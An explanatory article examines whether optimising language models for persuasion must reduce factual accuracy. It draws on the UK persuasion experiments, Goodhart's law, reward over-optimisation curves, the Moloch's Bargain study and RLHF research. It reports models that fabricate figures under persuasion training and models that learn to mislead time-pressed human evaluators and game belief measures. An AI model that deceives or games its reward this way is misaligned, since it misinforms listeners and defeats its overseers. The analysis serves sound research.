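# Must persuasive language models be less accurate?

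## What counts as persuasion, accuracy and a tradeoff

In large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changes that make a model better at shifting people's opinions tend to make its factual claims less accurate. This pattern is called the persuasion–accuracy tradeoff. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, based on three experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in the UK.

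The reason for this pattern is less clear. It could be inherent to persuasion, so that any sufficiently persuasive speaker ends up saying false things. It could come from training that rewards models only for persuading. Or it could be a defect in the models available in 2025 that a developer could fix. Telling these explanations apart requires some terms, mostly from survey research and machine learning.

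### Persuasive effect

A model's persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, after a conversation, between people the model tried to persuade and a control group that had no such conversation. Participants give their opinion by rating their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. For example, if the control group averages 48 on "Bus travel should be free" and the people who talked with the model average 57, the persuasive effect is 57 − 48 = 9 percentage points. That average could mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that a fifth of the people moved by 45 and the rest not at all.

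The control group accounts for changes in people's answers that have nothing to do with the model. Some studies do without one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared each participant's belief before and after the conversation, because earlier work with the same design had found almost no change in people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) replaced human listeners with a simulated receiver, a second language model that plays the listener and outputs its belief as a probability. A rise of 0.3 in that probability is not equivalent to a 30-point shift in human opinion, though both are called persuasion.

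### Claims, accuracy and information density

A claim is a statement in a model's message that someone can check against evidence. "Ridership rose by 40% in the first city to abolish fares" is a claim, but "Everyone deserves to get to work" is not, and the political position the model argues for usually isn't either. Accuracy describes the claims rather than the conclusion, since a speaker can defend a true conclusion with false claims or a false one with true claims. Costello and colleagues had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards argue *against* conspiracy theories. Nearly all the theories were false, so the model was usually defending a true conclusion, yet 11.8% of its claims were plainly false. True claims can also mislead, which a later section covers.

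To measure claim accuracy, researchers extract the claims from a conversation and score each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). When there are hundreds of thousands of claims, another language model with web search scores them. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave a sample to professional fact-checkers, whose scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. They summarised the scores as a mean (77 out of 100 over all their experiments) and as the share of claims that scored above 50 (81%). These two figures are similar here, but they can differ.

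A hypothetical message makes ten claims in favour of free buses. Six are solid and score 100, three are loose and score 55, and one is made up and scores 5. A writer could then revise the message by either exaggerating the three loose claims a little more or making the six solid ones vaguer.

| Version of the message | Scores of the ten claims | Mean score | Share above 50 | Share below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
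| Original | six at 100, three at 55, one at 5 | 77 | 90% | 10% |
| Loose claims stretched | six at 100, three at 45, one at 5 | 74 | 60% | 10% |
| Solid claims blurred | six at 60, three at 55, one at 5 | 53 | 90% | 10% |

Stretching the loose claims lowers the mean by 3 points and the share by 30. Blurring the solid claims lowers the mean by 24 points but leaves the share unchanged. The last column, which uses the cut-off at which Costello and colleagues call a claim explicitly false, does not change in either case. A statement such as "accuracy fell by ten points" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

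Information density is the number of checkable claims, true or false, that a model makes in one conversation. Density and accuracy can vary independently. A conversation with 4 claims, 1 of them false, is 75% accurate, and so is one with 20 claims, 5 of them false, though the second listener has heard five times as many false claims. The count also depends on which claims are included. Costello and colleagues found about 35 claims per conversation, but only 12 or 13 when they counted just the substantive ones relevant to the belief under discussion. A conversation without any claims has no accuracy score, and Hackenburg and colleagues left such conversations out of their accuracy averages.

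None of these numbers measures lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, uses the usual definition of a lie, a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to accept as true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes dishonesty, where a system asserts the contrary of what it internally "believes", from incompetence, where it never formed an accurate belief. A claim that scores 5 could result from either. Both misinform the listener, but they would probably need different fixes.

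### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

Prompting takes the least work. Someone writes instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, without changing the model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight such prompts. In the plainest, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while in others they prescribed a technique, such as telling stories or presenting plenty of facts and evidence. An instruction to use only accurate claims while persuading, called a truth constraint, is also a prompt.

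Supervised fine-tuning is a form of post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from general text. Developers choose conversations for the model to imitate and adjust its internal parameters to make it more likely to produce similar text. For persuasion, the natural choice is conversations after which people's views had shifted most, and the UK experiments used roughly 9,000 of these. The model picks up whatever the conversations contain, which may include what made them persuasive as well as their tone, length and mistakes.

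A reward model scores another model's replies, in this case by predicting how far each one will shift a person's belief. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 persuasive conversations, then used it for best-of-k selection. At each turn, the talking model drafts k replies (12 in one study, 20 in another), the reward model scores them, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score. Selection changes which replies participants see, but it doesn't train the talking model, which might have written any of those replies anyway.

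Reinforcement learning does teach the talking model. The model writes a reply, the training procedure attaches a numerical reward to it, and an update makes well-rewarded replies more likely and badly rewarded ones less so. Over many rounds this can carry a model to text that it would hardly ever have produced at the start. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out that fine-tuning by imitation works token by token (a token is a word or part of one), whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback judges the whole response. He also warns that the reward in such training is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and that a model can over-optimise it. In outcome-only training the proxy is belief change and nothing else. The version that Wei and colleagues ran comes very close to that:

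reward = (final belief − starting belief) + 0.1 × format score

The format score rewards a properly laid-out answer. No term in the formula depends on whether the message's claims are true. A developer can add a term for accuracy and weight it against persuasion, which a later section covers.

### Tradeoffs and the Pareto frontier

Suppose someone tests four set-ups of a model:

| Set-up | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
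|---|---|---|
| A | 6 points | 90% |
| B | 9 points | 85% |
| C | 8 points | 80% |
| D | 12 points | 70% |

B is both more persuasive and more accurate than C, so C is a worse choice than B for anyone who cares about persuasion and accuracy. The other three are all defensible, because moving from A to B, or from B to D, increases persuasion but reduces accuracy. A, B and D form the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which neither persuasion nor accuracy can be improved without reducing the other.

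The word "tradeoff" needs care for two reasons. First, a developer who moves from A to C will see persuasion rise and accuracy fall, and may report a tradeoff, but part of that loss was avoidable because B was available. Second, a frontier drawn through tested set-ups shows only what people have tried. A fifth set-up with 12 points and 90% would be better than all four. Wei and colleagues plot a frontier of this kind, with forbidden persuasion tactics in place of inaccuracy. It describes their models and training recipes, not the frontier of all possible messages, which nobody has drawn.

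### Three senses of "inherent"

People who call the tradeoff inherent may mean any of three things:

a) The most persuasive possible message contains falsehood. Even an ideal persuader, with unlimited skill and knowledge, would have to say false things to reach the maximum.

b) Training for persuasion alone yields falsehood by default. A developer who rewards belief change and takes no other precaution will usually get a less accurate model.

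c) Current models happen to show the pattern.

Training can make a model produce falsehoods by default, even when the most persuasive possible message is entirely true, and this can happen with every model on the market. In an invented example, a model drafts replies on some topic. Just under 80% of its drafts are true but rather dull, and each would move a listener by 6 points. Another 20% contain a made-up statistic, and each would move the listener by 9. One draft in a thousand is true and would move the listener by 10, because it uses exactly the right piece of evidence.

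The most persuasive message here is a true one. Under best-of-12 selection with a perfect reward model, the 12 drafts include that brilliant message only about 1% of the time, but they include at least one draft with a fake statistic about 93% of the time. The reply sent is therefore false in roughly 92% of cases, up from 20% without selection, and the average effect rises from 6.6 to 8.8 points. Anyone who tested this system would correctly report a steep tradeoff, but the tradeoff would arise because the best true message was hard to find. With 5,000 drafts, that message would appear and be selected more than 99% of the time.

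The numbers in this example were chosen to make the point, and real models may not behave this way, but there is some evidence for the general pattern. Wei and colleagues looked at which tactics were associated with large belief shifts in their simulated listener. Misrepresentation and false information ranked near the top, but some honest tactics, including plain logical appeal, also had a positive association. A reward for belief change does not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, so training can favor whichever are easiest to discover. Because these results are correlations and the listener was a machine, they do not establish that honest tactics alone could have shifted beliefs as much.

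Each sense needs different evidence. Tests of existing models are enough to establish that those models show the pattern. Showing what training does by default requires training runs, preferably with several methods. Evidence about the best possible message has to be indirect, because no experiment can search all messages.

### Why freedom to lie cannot lower the maximum

One part of the argument over the best possible message needs no experiment. Let M be the set of all messages that a persuader could send and T the set of true ones. Every message in T is also in M. Write P(m) for the persuasive effect of message m. Then

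max of P(m) over M ≥ max of P(m) over T.

A persuader who is free to lie can send any message a truthful one can, so its best message is at least as persuasive. If the most persuasive message happens to be true, both can send it, and honesty doesn't limit persuasion. But an actual model with permission to lie may easily do worse than a truthful one by choosing clumsy lies over good evidence.

The inequality also assumes that P(m) stays the same whichever rule the persuader is under, meaning that the listener responds to a given message in the same way. Economists who model persuasion as a game drop that assumption, because the listener in their models knows the rules. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender who may leave things out but cannot state a falsehood, and notes that this restriction can help or hurt the sender, depending on what the sender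 and listener want. It could help because buyers have more reason to believe a seller who calls a car sound if only sellers of sound cars may say so. A chatbot with a public and credible reputation for accuracy could similarly persuade better than one without. The experiments mostly leave this effect out. Costello and colleagues, for example, told participants about any deception only after they had given their final ratings, so nobody could discount a message in advance because its sender was allowed to lie.

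If the listener's response is held fixed, the dispute is over whether a persuader who is free to lie can be more persuasive than one who must tell the truth, and by how much. Costello and colleagues describe two possibilities. True positions may have more and better evidence behind them, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, so lies would add little. Or a persuader may need only claims that look like facts, and one "unconstrained by the truth" can choose the most compelling version of each. The answer may well vary by topic, since there is more true evidence that smoking causes cancer than would fit in any conversation, but very little to support the claim that the Earth is flat.

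## The case that optimising for persuasion must cost accuracy

Outcome-only training rewards a model for changing people's beliefs, whether or not its claims are true. The argument is that this must reduce accuracy over thousands of conversations, because training reinforces whatever persuades people, and true statements are only some of what persuades them.

This is an application of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The law applies when a proxy stands in for a goal. A developer who wants to convince people with good reasons could reasonably use belief change as the proxy, since good reasons often change beliefs. The law doesn't apply if the developer wants only to change beliefs, because belief change is then the goal itself, and a lie that changes beliefs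 achieves it.

A reward model only predicts belief change, so a message can score well without persuading anyone. A message can also persuade people with false claims. This second problem threatens accuracy, and a reward model that predicted persuasion perfectly would not fix it.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

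The simplest is regressional. The proxy is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. For persuasion, suppose a message's effect P is the sum of H, the points it earns through honest content, and X, the points it earns in any other way, such as an invented statistic. If H and X are independent and normally distributed, then for messages with a given P

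expected H = mean H + (P − mean P) × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Say H averages 5 points, X averages 1, and the two have equal variance. A message with an effect of 10 is four points above average, and we should expect two of those points to come from each source, giving H = 7 and X = 3. The dishonest share of the effect has risen from 17% to 30%, although the honest part has grown as well. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

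How much optimising for persuasion reduces accuracy depends on the most extreme cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives only a weak version of the law when the noise is normally distributed. If the noise instead has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that extreme values are much more common, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on whether the most persuasive lies are more persuasive than the most persuasive truths. They might be, since an invented statistic can be more striking than any the facts support. But listeners may stop believing figures that seem too good, and nobody's opinion can move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale.

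In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. People tend to hedge when they are unsure, so in ordinary conversation a confident tone is some evidence that the speaker knows the subject. If a model is trained until it states everything with total confidence, its tone is no longer evidence of knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The learned rule relating the proxy to the goal may have been too simple from the start, or the relationship itself may change at the extreme, for instance if listeners welcome confidence up to a point and then take the speaker for a salesman.

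Causal Goodhart comes from confusing correlation with cause. Suppose messages that cite studies persuade better because writers with good evidence tend to cite it. A model can learn to add citations without having the evidence, which leaves its claims as weakly supported as before. A persuader can also act on the measurement directly, as a teacher might raise a class's grades without teaching anything. The models that Wei and colleagues trained to argue court cases came close to this with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

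The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. A campaign might pay a contractor for each point of opinion change in a survey taken straight after the conversation. The contractor finds that invented local crime figures work well, because the survey ends before anyone can look them up. The campaign wanted lasting support, but the opinion changes it paid for may reverse once people check the figures. A sufficiently capable model could take the contractor's role itself.

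### The over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used models of the GPT-3 generation to measure how a proxy fails as optimisation increases. Human ratings were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

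They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's output had moved from where it started, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each reply has become, averaged over the optimised model's replies. It is measured in nats. At zero nothing has changed, and at 1 nat the replies have become about 2.7 times as likely on (geometric) average.

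The curves they fitted are

best-of-k selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold score, measured relative to its starting value, and d is the square root of the divergence. α sets how steeply the gold score would rise if optimisation had no harmful effect, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both are fitted, and their values differ between the two methods. Under best-of-k selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, though Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails very close to d = 0.

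Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k curve using values of k up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more data also gave better gold scores. The amount of over-optimisation was about the same for larger language models. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. They expected no adversarial Goodhart because they judged the models of the time too weak for it.

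The curves are only indirect evidence about accuracy. In a persuasion experiment, the gold score would be how much listeners actually changed their beliefs. The curves would then describe a model that ends up less persuasive than its reward model predicted, which is a different failure from persuading people with falsehoods. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between what raters reward and what people really want. A larger reward model would predict persuasion better, but if false messages do persuade better, it would also be better at identifying them.

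### How hard best-of-k selection pushes

The same yardstick applies to the UK experiments. Rank every reply the model might write from worst to best, and let u be a reply's position between 0 and 1. An unselected reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The best of k drafts falls at position u with density k·u^(k−1), so that is also how many times more likely selection has made it. Averaging the logarithm gives ln k + (k − 1) × (average of ln u), and for the best of k drafts the average of ln u is −1/k. Therefore

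divergence = ln k − (k − 1)/k.

| Number of drafts, k | Divergence in nats | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (UK experiments) | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| 20 (UK experiments) | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 (Gao and colleagues) | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 (Gao and colleagues) | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Selecting from 12 drafts puts only light pressure on a single reply. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, and selecting from 12 drafts would achieve 75% of the maximum gain before the score starts to fall.

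However, the reward model selected a reply at every turn, and conversations averaged seven turns, so the divergence over a whole conversation adds up to roughly 11 nats with 12 drafts and 14 with 20. This could matter a good deal for persuasion, since the gains from each turn may accumulate. It matters less for accuracy, because the share of true claims in a conversation is more or less an average over its replies, which doesn't grow with the number of turns. The formula also assumes that the drafts differ. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models' replies were too similar for selection to make much difference, which would explain why it added only about 0.6 points to those models' persuasive effect.

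The UK experiments also included Llama models, which are open, meaning that anyone can download and retrain them. With these models, using a reward model to select the best of 12 drafts raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Both changes were statistically significant, but a very weak correlation between accuracy and the reward model's score could produce a fall of that size. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If we also assume that the accuracy of replies has a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of about −0.07 would be enough. The reward model may therefore have favoured less accurate replies only slightly, and even that may have been due to something else that tends to accompany inaccuracy.

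The experiment also can't show what heavier optimisation would produce. Selecting from 12 drafts can make a reply at most 12 times as likely, so a type of lie that appears in one draft in 10,000 will appear in at most 12 of every 10,000 replies, however persuasive it is. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the previous one. If 20% of a model's messages are false and each update multiplies the odds of a false message by 1.05, 97% will be false after 100 updates.

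Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-k selection to achieve the same improvement or the same damage, so it isn't necessarily worse at equal divergence. They advise against using divergence to compare the two.

### Selection and drift

So far the argument has assumed that false messages score higher, so optimisation selects for them. This selection requires three conditions. The model must produce false messages at least sometimes. Those messages must earn more reward on average than true ones, either because falsehood itself persuades or because something that accompanies it does. And nothing in the reward or the listener's reaction can cancel that advantage.

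Accuracy can also decline when false messages have no advantage. To be accurate, a model has to recall the right figure, stay within its source and leave a gap where it has no information. It learned these habits in earlier training. If persuasion training then changes the model's parameters for other reasons and does not reward accuracy, the habits may weaken. Most accidental changes to a correct statistic make it wrong. This process, which we can call drift, occurs only if the training alters the model, the habits are fragile enough for the changes to disturb them, and nothing keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

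The best-of-k result is more useful than its size suggests because the talking model's parameters never changed, so drift cannot account for the fall in accuracy. Under reinforcement learning, both mechanisms are possible. Wei and colleagues found that their models fabricated more and also became worse at recognising fabrications, which seems to reflect both.

Drift and selection also call for different remedies. If drift is the problem, a small reward for accuracy should restore the model's earlier habits with little or no loss of persuasiveness, since the false claims weren't persuasive anyway. If selection is the problem, removing any false claim makes the model less persuasive, unless it can find a true claim that works as well. Someone who thinks the tradeoff is a real constraint is assuming selection, and also that the false claims are much more persuasive than the true ones that could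 replace them.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the argument with models that competed for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements based on the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be appealing and to remain faithful to the source text.

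OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters from a dataset of personas. The characters each read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose the message they preferred. The model was then trained on these responses by two methods, neither of which rewarded accuracy. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In what El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict the characters' thoughts.

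Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for problems. These are the results for text feedback, with the gain given as the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50%:

| Task and problem | Model | Gain in points | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
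| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone although the product description never mentioned silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

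The abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them sound dramatic. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. This is the result for Qwen, whose flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, a clear increase, though such posts were still uncommon. The sales figures are much weaker. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The run that gained 6.3 points used rejection fine-tuning, and its deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback and amounts to three or four more deceptive pitches out of 1,024.

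The disinformation check is also narrower than its name suggests, because it flags only numbers that appear in a message but not in its source text. It would therefore count a correct figure from elsewhere as disinformation and miss a false statement that contains no number. The check is a reasonable measure of whether a model sticks to its source, which overlaps with claim accuracy but isn't the same.

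Two results don't fit a simple trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training by either method, but its sales barely improved. Drift could explain this, but so could chance, since there were only about 9 flagged pitches before training and 13 to 15 afterwards. Llama won more likes on social media after training, while the number of its posts flagged for adding unsupported numbers fell from about 80 to 57. Its accuracy improved by this measure even though its reward, like Qwen's, gave no credit for accuracy.

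How much of this carries over to people is uncertain. In a check on the sales task, 38 people compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. That is close to the simulated gain, but the significance test treats the 925 answers as independent even though they came from only 38 people, so it overstates the strength of the result. The check also doesn't establish that the misrepresentations made the pitches more appealing, and it leaves out elections and social media. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, the gains held up and misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, but the average rise in election disinformation disappeared. They also note that real users know things about the world and may punish fabrication, which could weaken the effect.

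### Training on human approval

A related worry is that training may make models more persuasive when nobody intended it. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the goal is correct answers but the training signal is whether people think the answers are correct. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training, the models convinced the evaluators more often but did not get more answers right. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems.

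Being convincing was a way to win approval in that study, so the result is perhaps the clearest evidence from human evaluators that rewarding a model for being believed can make it more convincing without making it more correct. But the evaluators were short of time, and would presumably have caught more errors if they had had longer to check. Later work suggests the same. Wei and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which optimisation against human feedback increased deceptive behaviour, and one from 2026 in which the behaviour sometimes spread to areas unrelated to the training.

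### Where the argument stops

Goodhart's law predicts that a proxy will stop tracking the goal when it is optimised, but not that the two will move in opposite directions. When the reward has no term for truth, accuracy can rise or fall, depending on whether the more persuasive messages in a given setting are also the less accurate ones. For Llama's social media posts, they apparently weren't. Similarly, when Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate the most persuasive conversations in the UK experiments, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, while persuasion hardly changed. The models may have become more accurate by imitating conversations that a stronger model had written.

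Cheng and You's *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) offers a different kind of counterexample. They used reinforcement learning to make a small Llama model much more persuasive towards simulated listeners, within a theory in which the persuader gains by choosing what to reveal. In that theory the listener knows the persuader's rule for what to reveal and draws the correct conclusions from it. The persuader therefore cannot profit from plain deception, which leaves room for optimised persuasion without lies. The experiment is less conclusive. The reward was still the listener's final position, and Cheng and You set out to measure persuasive gain and the amount of information revealed, so a model could achieve a large persuasive gain while saying false things.

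The listener's ability to check claims also matters. A reward based on belief change doesn't measure truth directly, but it can still favour accuracy if listeners notice falsehoods and resist them. The UK reward model learned from opinions that participants gave immediately after the conversation, when few would have looked anything up. Feedback collected later could reward accuracy too, though political claims rarely get any. For example, a shop that scored its sales model on purchases minus returns would reward accuracy to some extent, because customers would return a case that turned out not to be silicone.

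The argument is therefore strongest as a description of what happens by default when a developer rewards immediate belief change in people who cannot easily check what they are told. That covers many plausible uses. But the argument doesn't establish that the most persuasive message on a topic is false, or that a developer who also rewards accuracy would have to give up much persuasion.

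## The case that inaccuracy comes from making more claims

Accuracy could fall even if false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. David Rand, a computational social scientist who worked on the UK experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that he doesn't think lies are more compelling than the truth. He thinks a persuader that needs a huge number of facts will eventually "run out of good ones" and fill the rest of its "fact quota" with worse ones.

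On this explanation, models persuade by supplying many claims. A model has learned only a limited number of claims about an issue that are true, relevant and helpful to its side. Once it has used those, it has to rely on material it learned less well or make something up. The falsehoods then result from the number of claims, so prompting a model for plenty of facts would be enough to produce them, without any training that rewards changing people's beliefs.

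### A simple model of running out

Suppose a language model makes its claims in order of confidence, starting with the one it is surest of. Write p(i) for the probability that the i-th claim is true. After n claims,

expected number of true claims = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)

average accuracy = (expected number of true claims) / n.

If p(i) falls with each claim, the average also falls, but more slowly, because it includes the earlier claims, which are more likely to be true. The number of true claims keeps rising, since even a doubtful claim is sometimes true.

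As an invented example, let p(i) = 0.90 − 0.02i. Ten claims are then 79% accurate on average and 25 claims are 64% accurate, although the 25th claim has only a 40% chance of being true. The probability should fall faster on issues where the model knows less:

| Evidence the model knows | Fall in p per claim | Accuracy of 10 claims | Accuracy of 25 claims | True claims among the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
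| Plenty | 1 point | 85% | 77% | 19 |
| Some | 2 points | 79% | 64% | 16 |
| Little | 4 points | 68% | 39% | 10 |

This assumes that the model can partly distinguish reliable claims from unreliable ones and uses the reliable ones first. If it picked claims from memory in random order, the first ten would be no more accurate on average than the next fifteen, and accuracy wouldn't depend on the number of claims.

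The cause of the shortage also matters. For some positions there is hardly any true evidence to find. For others the evidence exists but the model never learned it or can't recall it, so a search engine could help.

### How much the number of claims matters

In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the model one of eight prompts. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence, known as the information prompt, produced the most claims and the largest persuasive effect, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the prompt that simply told the model to be persuasive. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. With only eight prompts,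 a single one could strongly affect the correlation.

Random assignment means that the prompts caused the differences in persuasion, but not necessarily through the extra claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or more specific, and the 0.30 includes any effect of those changes.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all their experimental conditions, which differed in model, post-training and prompt. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers, such as GPT-4o.

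The figure of 0.30 points per claim explains some gains much better than others. When a reward model selected the open Llama models' replies, the models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for 0.35 points, only 15% of the 2.32 points gained from selection. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better claims or better wording.

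The number of claims explains persuasion better at the top of the range. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the language model, prompt, post-training and personalisation (whether the model had information about the participant). These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims, compared with 9.4 points and 5.6 claims for the average condition. The 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

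### How many of the added claims were true

The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking model rated 29.7% of their claims inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, 62% of them accurate, and fewer than 10 with other prompts, 78% of them accurate. Multiplying the number of claims by the share rated accurate gives a rough count of true and false claims, taking GPT-4o's numbers as exactly 25 and 10:

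| Condition | Claims | Share accurate | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, other prompts | 10 | 78% | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, information prompt | 25 | 62% | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Average condition | 5.6 | 84.0% | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive conversations | 22.1 | 70.3% | 15.5 | 6.6 |

With the information prompt, GPT-4o made 15 more claims, of which 7.7, or about half, were true. In the most persuasive conversations, about two-thirds of the 16.5 extra claims were true. Listeners heard two to three times as many true claims as before, but the percentage of claims that were true fell because they also heard four to seven times as many false ones.

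These counts are approximate because the published accuracy figure is an average over conversations, so a conversation with 3 claims counts as much as one with 40. Suppose one conversation has 10 claims, 90% of them true, and another has 40 claims, 50% of them true. Multiplying the average number of claims (25) by the average accuracy (70%) gives 17.5 true claims per conversation, but the real average is 14.5. If models run out of true claims, conversations with more claims will tend to be less accurate, and the table will overstate the number of true claims.

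The calculation also treats the longer conversation as the shorter one with extra claims added at the end. The information prompt might instead have made GPT-4o less accurate from the first sentence. An average of 62% could come from ten fairly good claims followed by fifteen poor ones, or from 25 mediocre ones. Scoring the claims by their position in the conversation would help distinguish these two cases.

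### Persuading without facts

If models persuade by supplying claims, they should be less persuasive without them. Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, using chatbots that argued for candidates in three national elections. Waldron (2026) summarises the results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. When Lin and colleagues prevented the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

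Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, made a similar comparison with an AI that tried to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories they believed. The AI normally reduced belief by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 points when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. That instruction took away logic as well as facts, and the AI told more stories instead.

Both experiments suggest that a model needs some facts to be very persuasive. They don't establish that 25 claims work better than 10.

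### Holding an AI to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of the number of claims. People discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the positions, spent about eight paid hours each on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, used the information prompt and still beat the debaters by 4.6 points.

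The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues reduced this advantage by delaying some of the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and limiting their length. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the average length was close to the debaters'.

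The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and lowered its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the debaters, who had received coaching by then, fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations stayed almost as long, at 6.4 turns instead of 6.5, so people leaving early does not explain the drop.

Participants' ratings suggest that the lost information mattered. They rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on making them feel understood and being enjoyable to talk to. But the limits changed several things at once. People had to wait a minute and a half for each reply, and short messages have less room for explanation as well as for claims.

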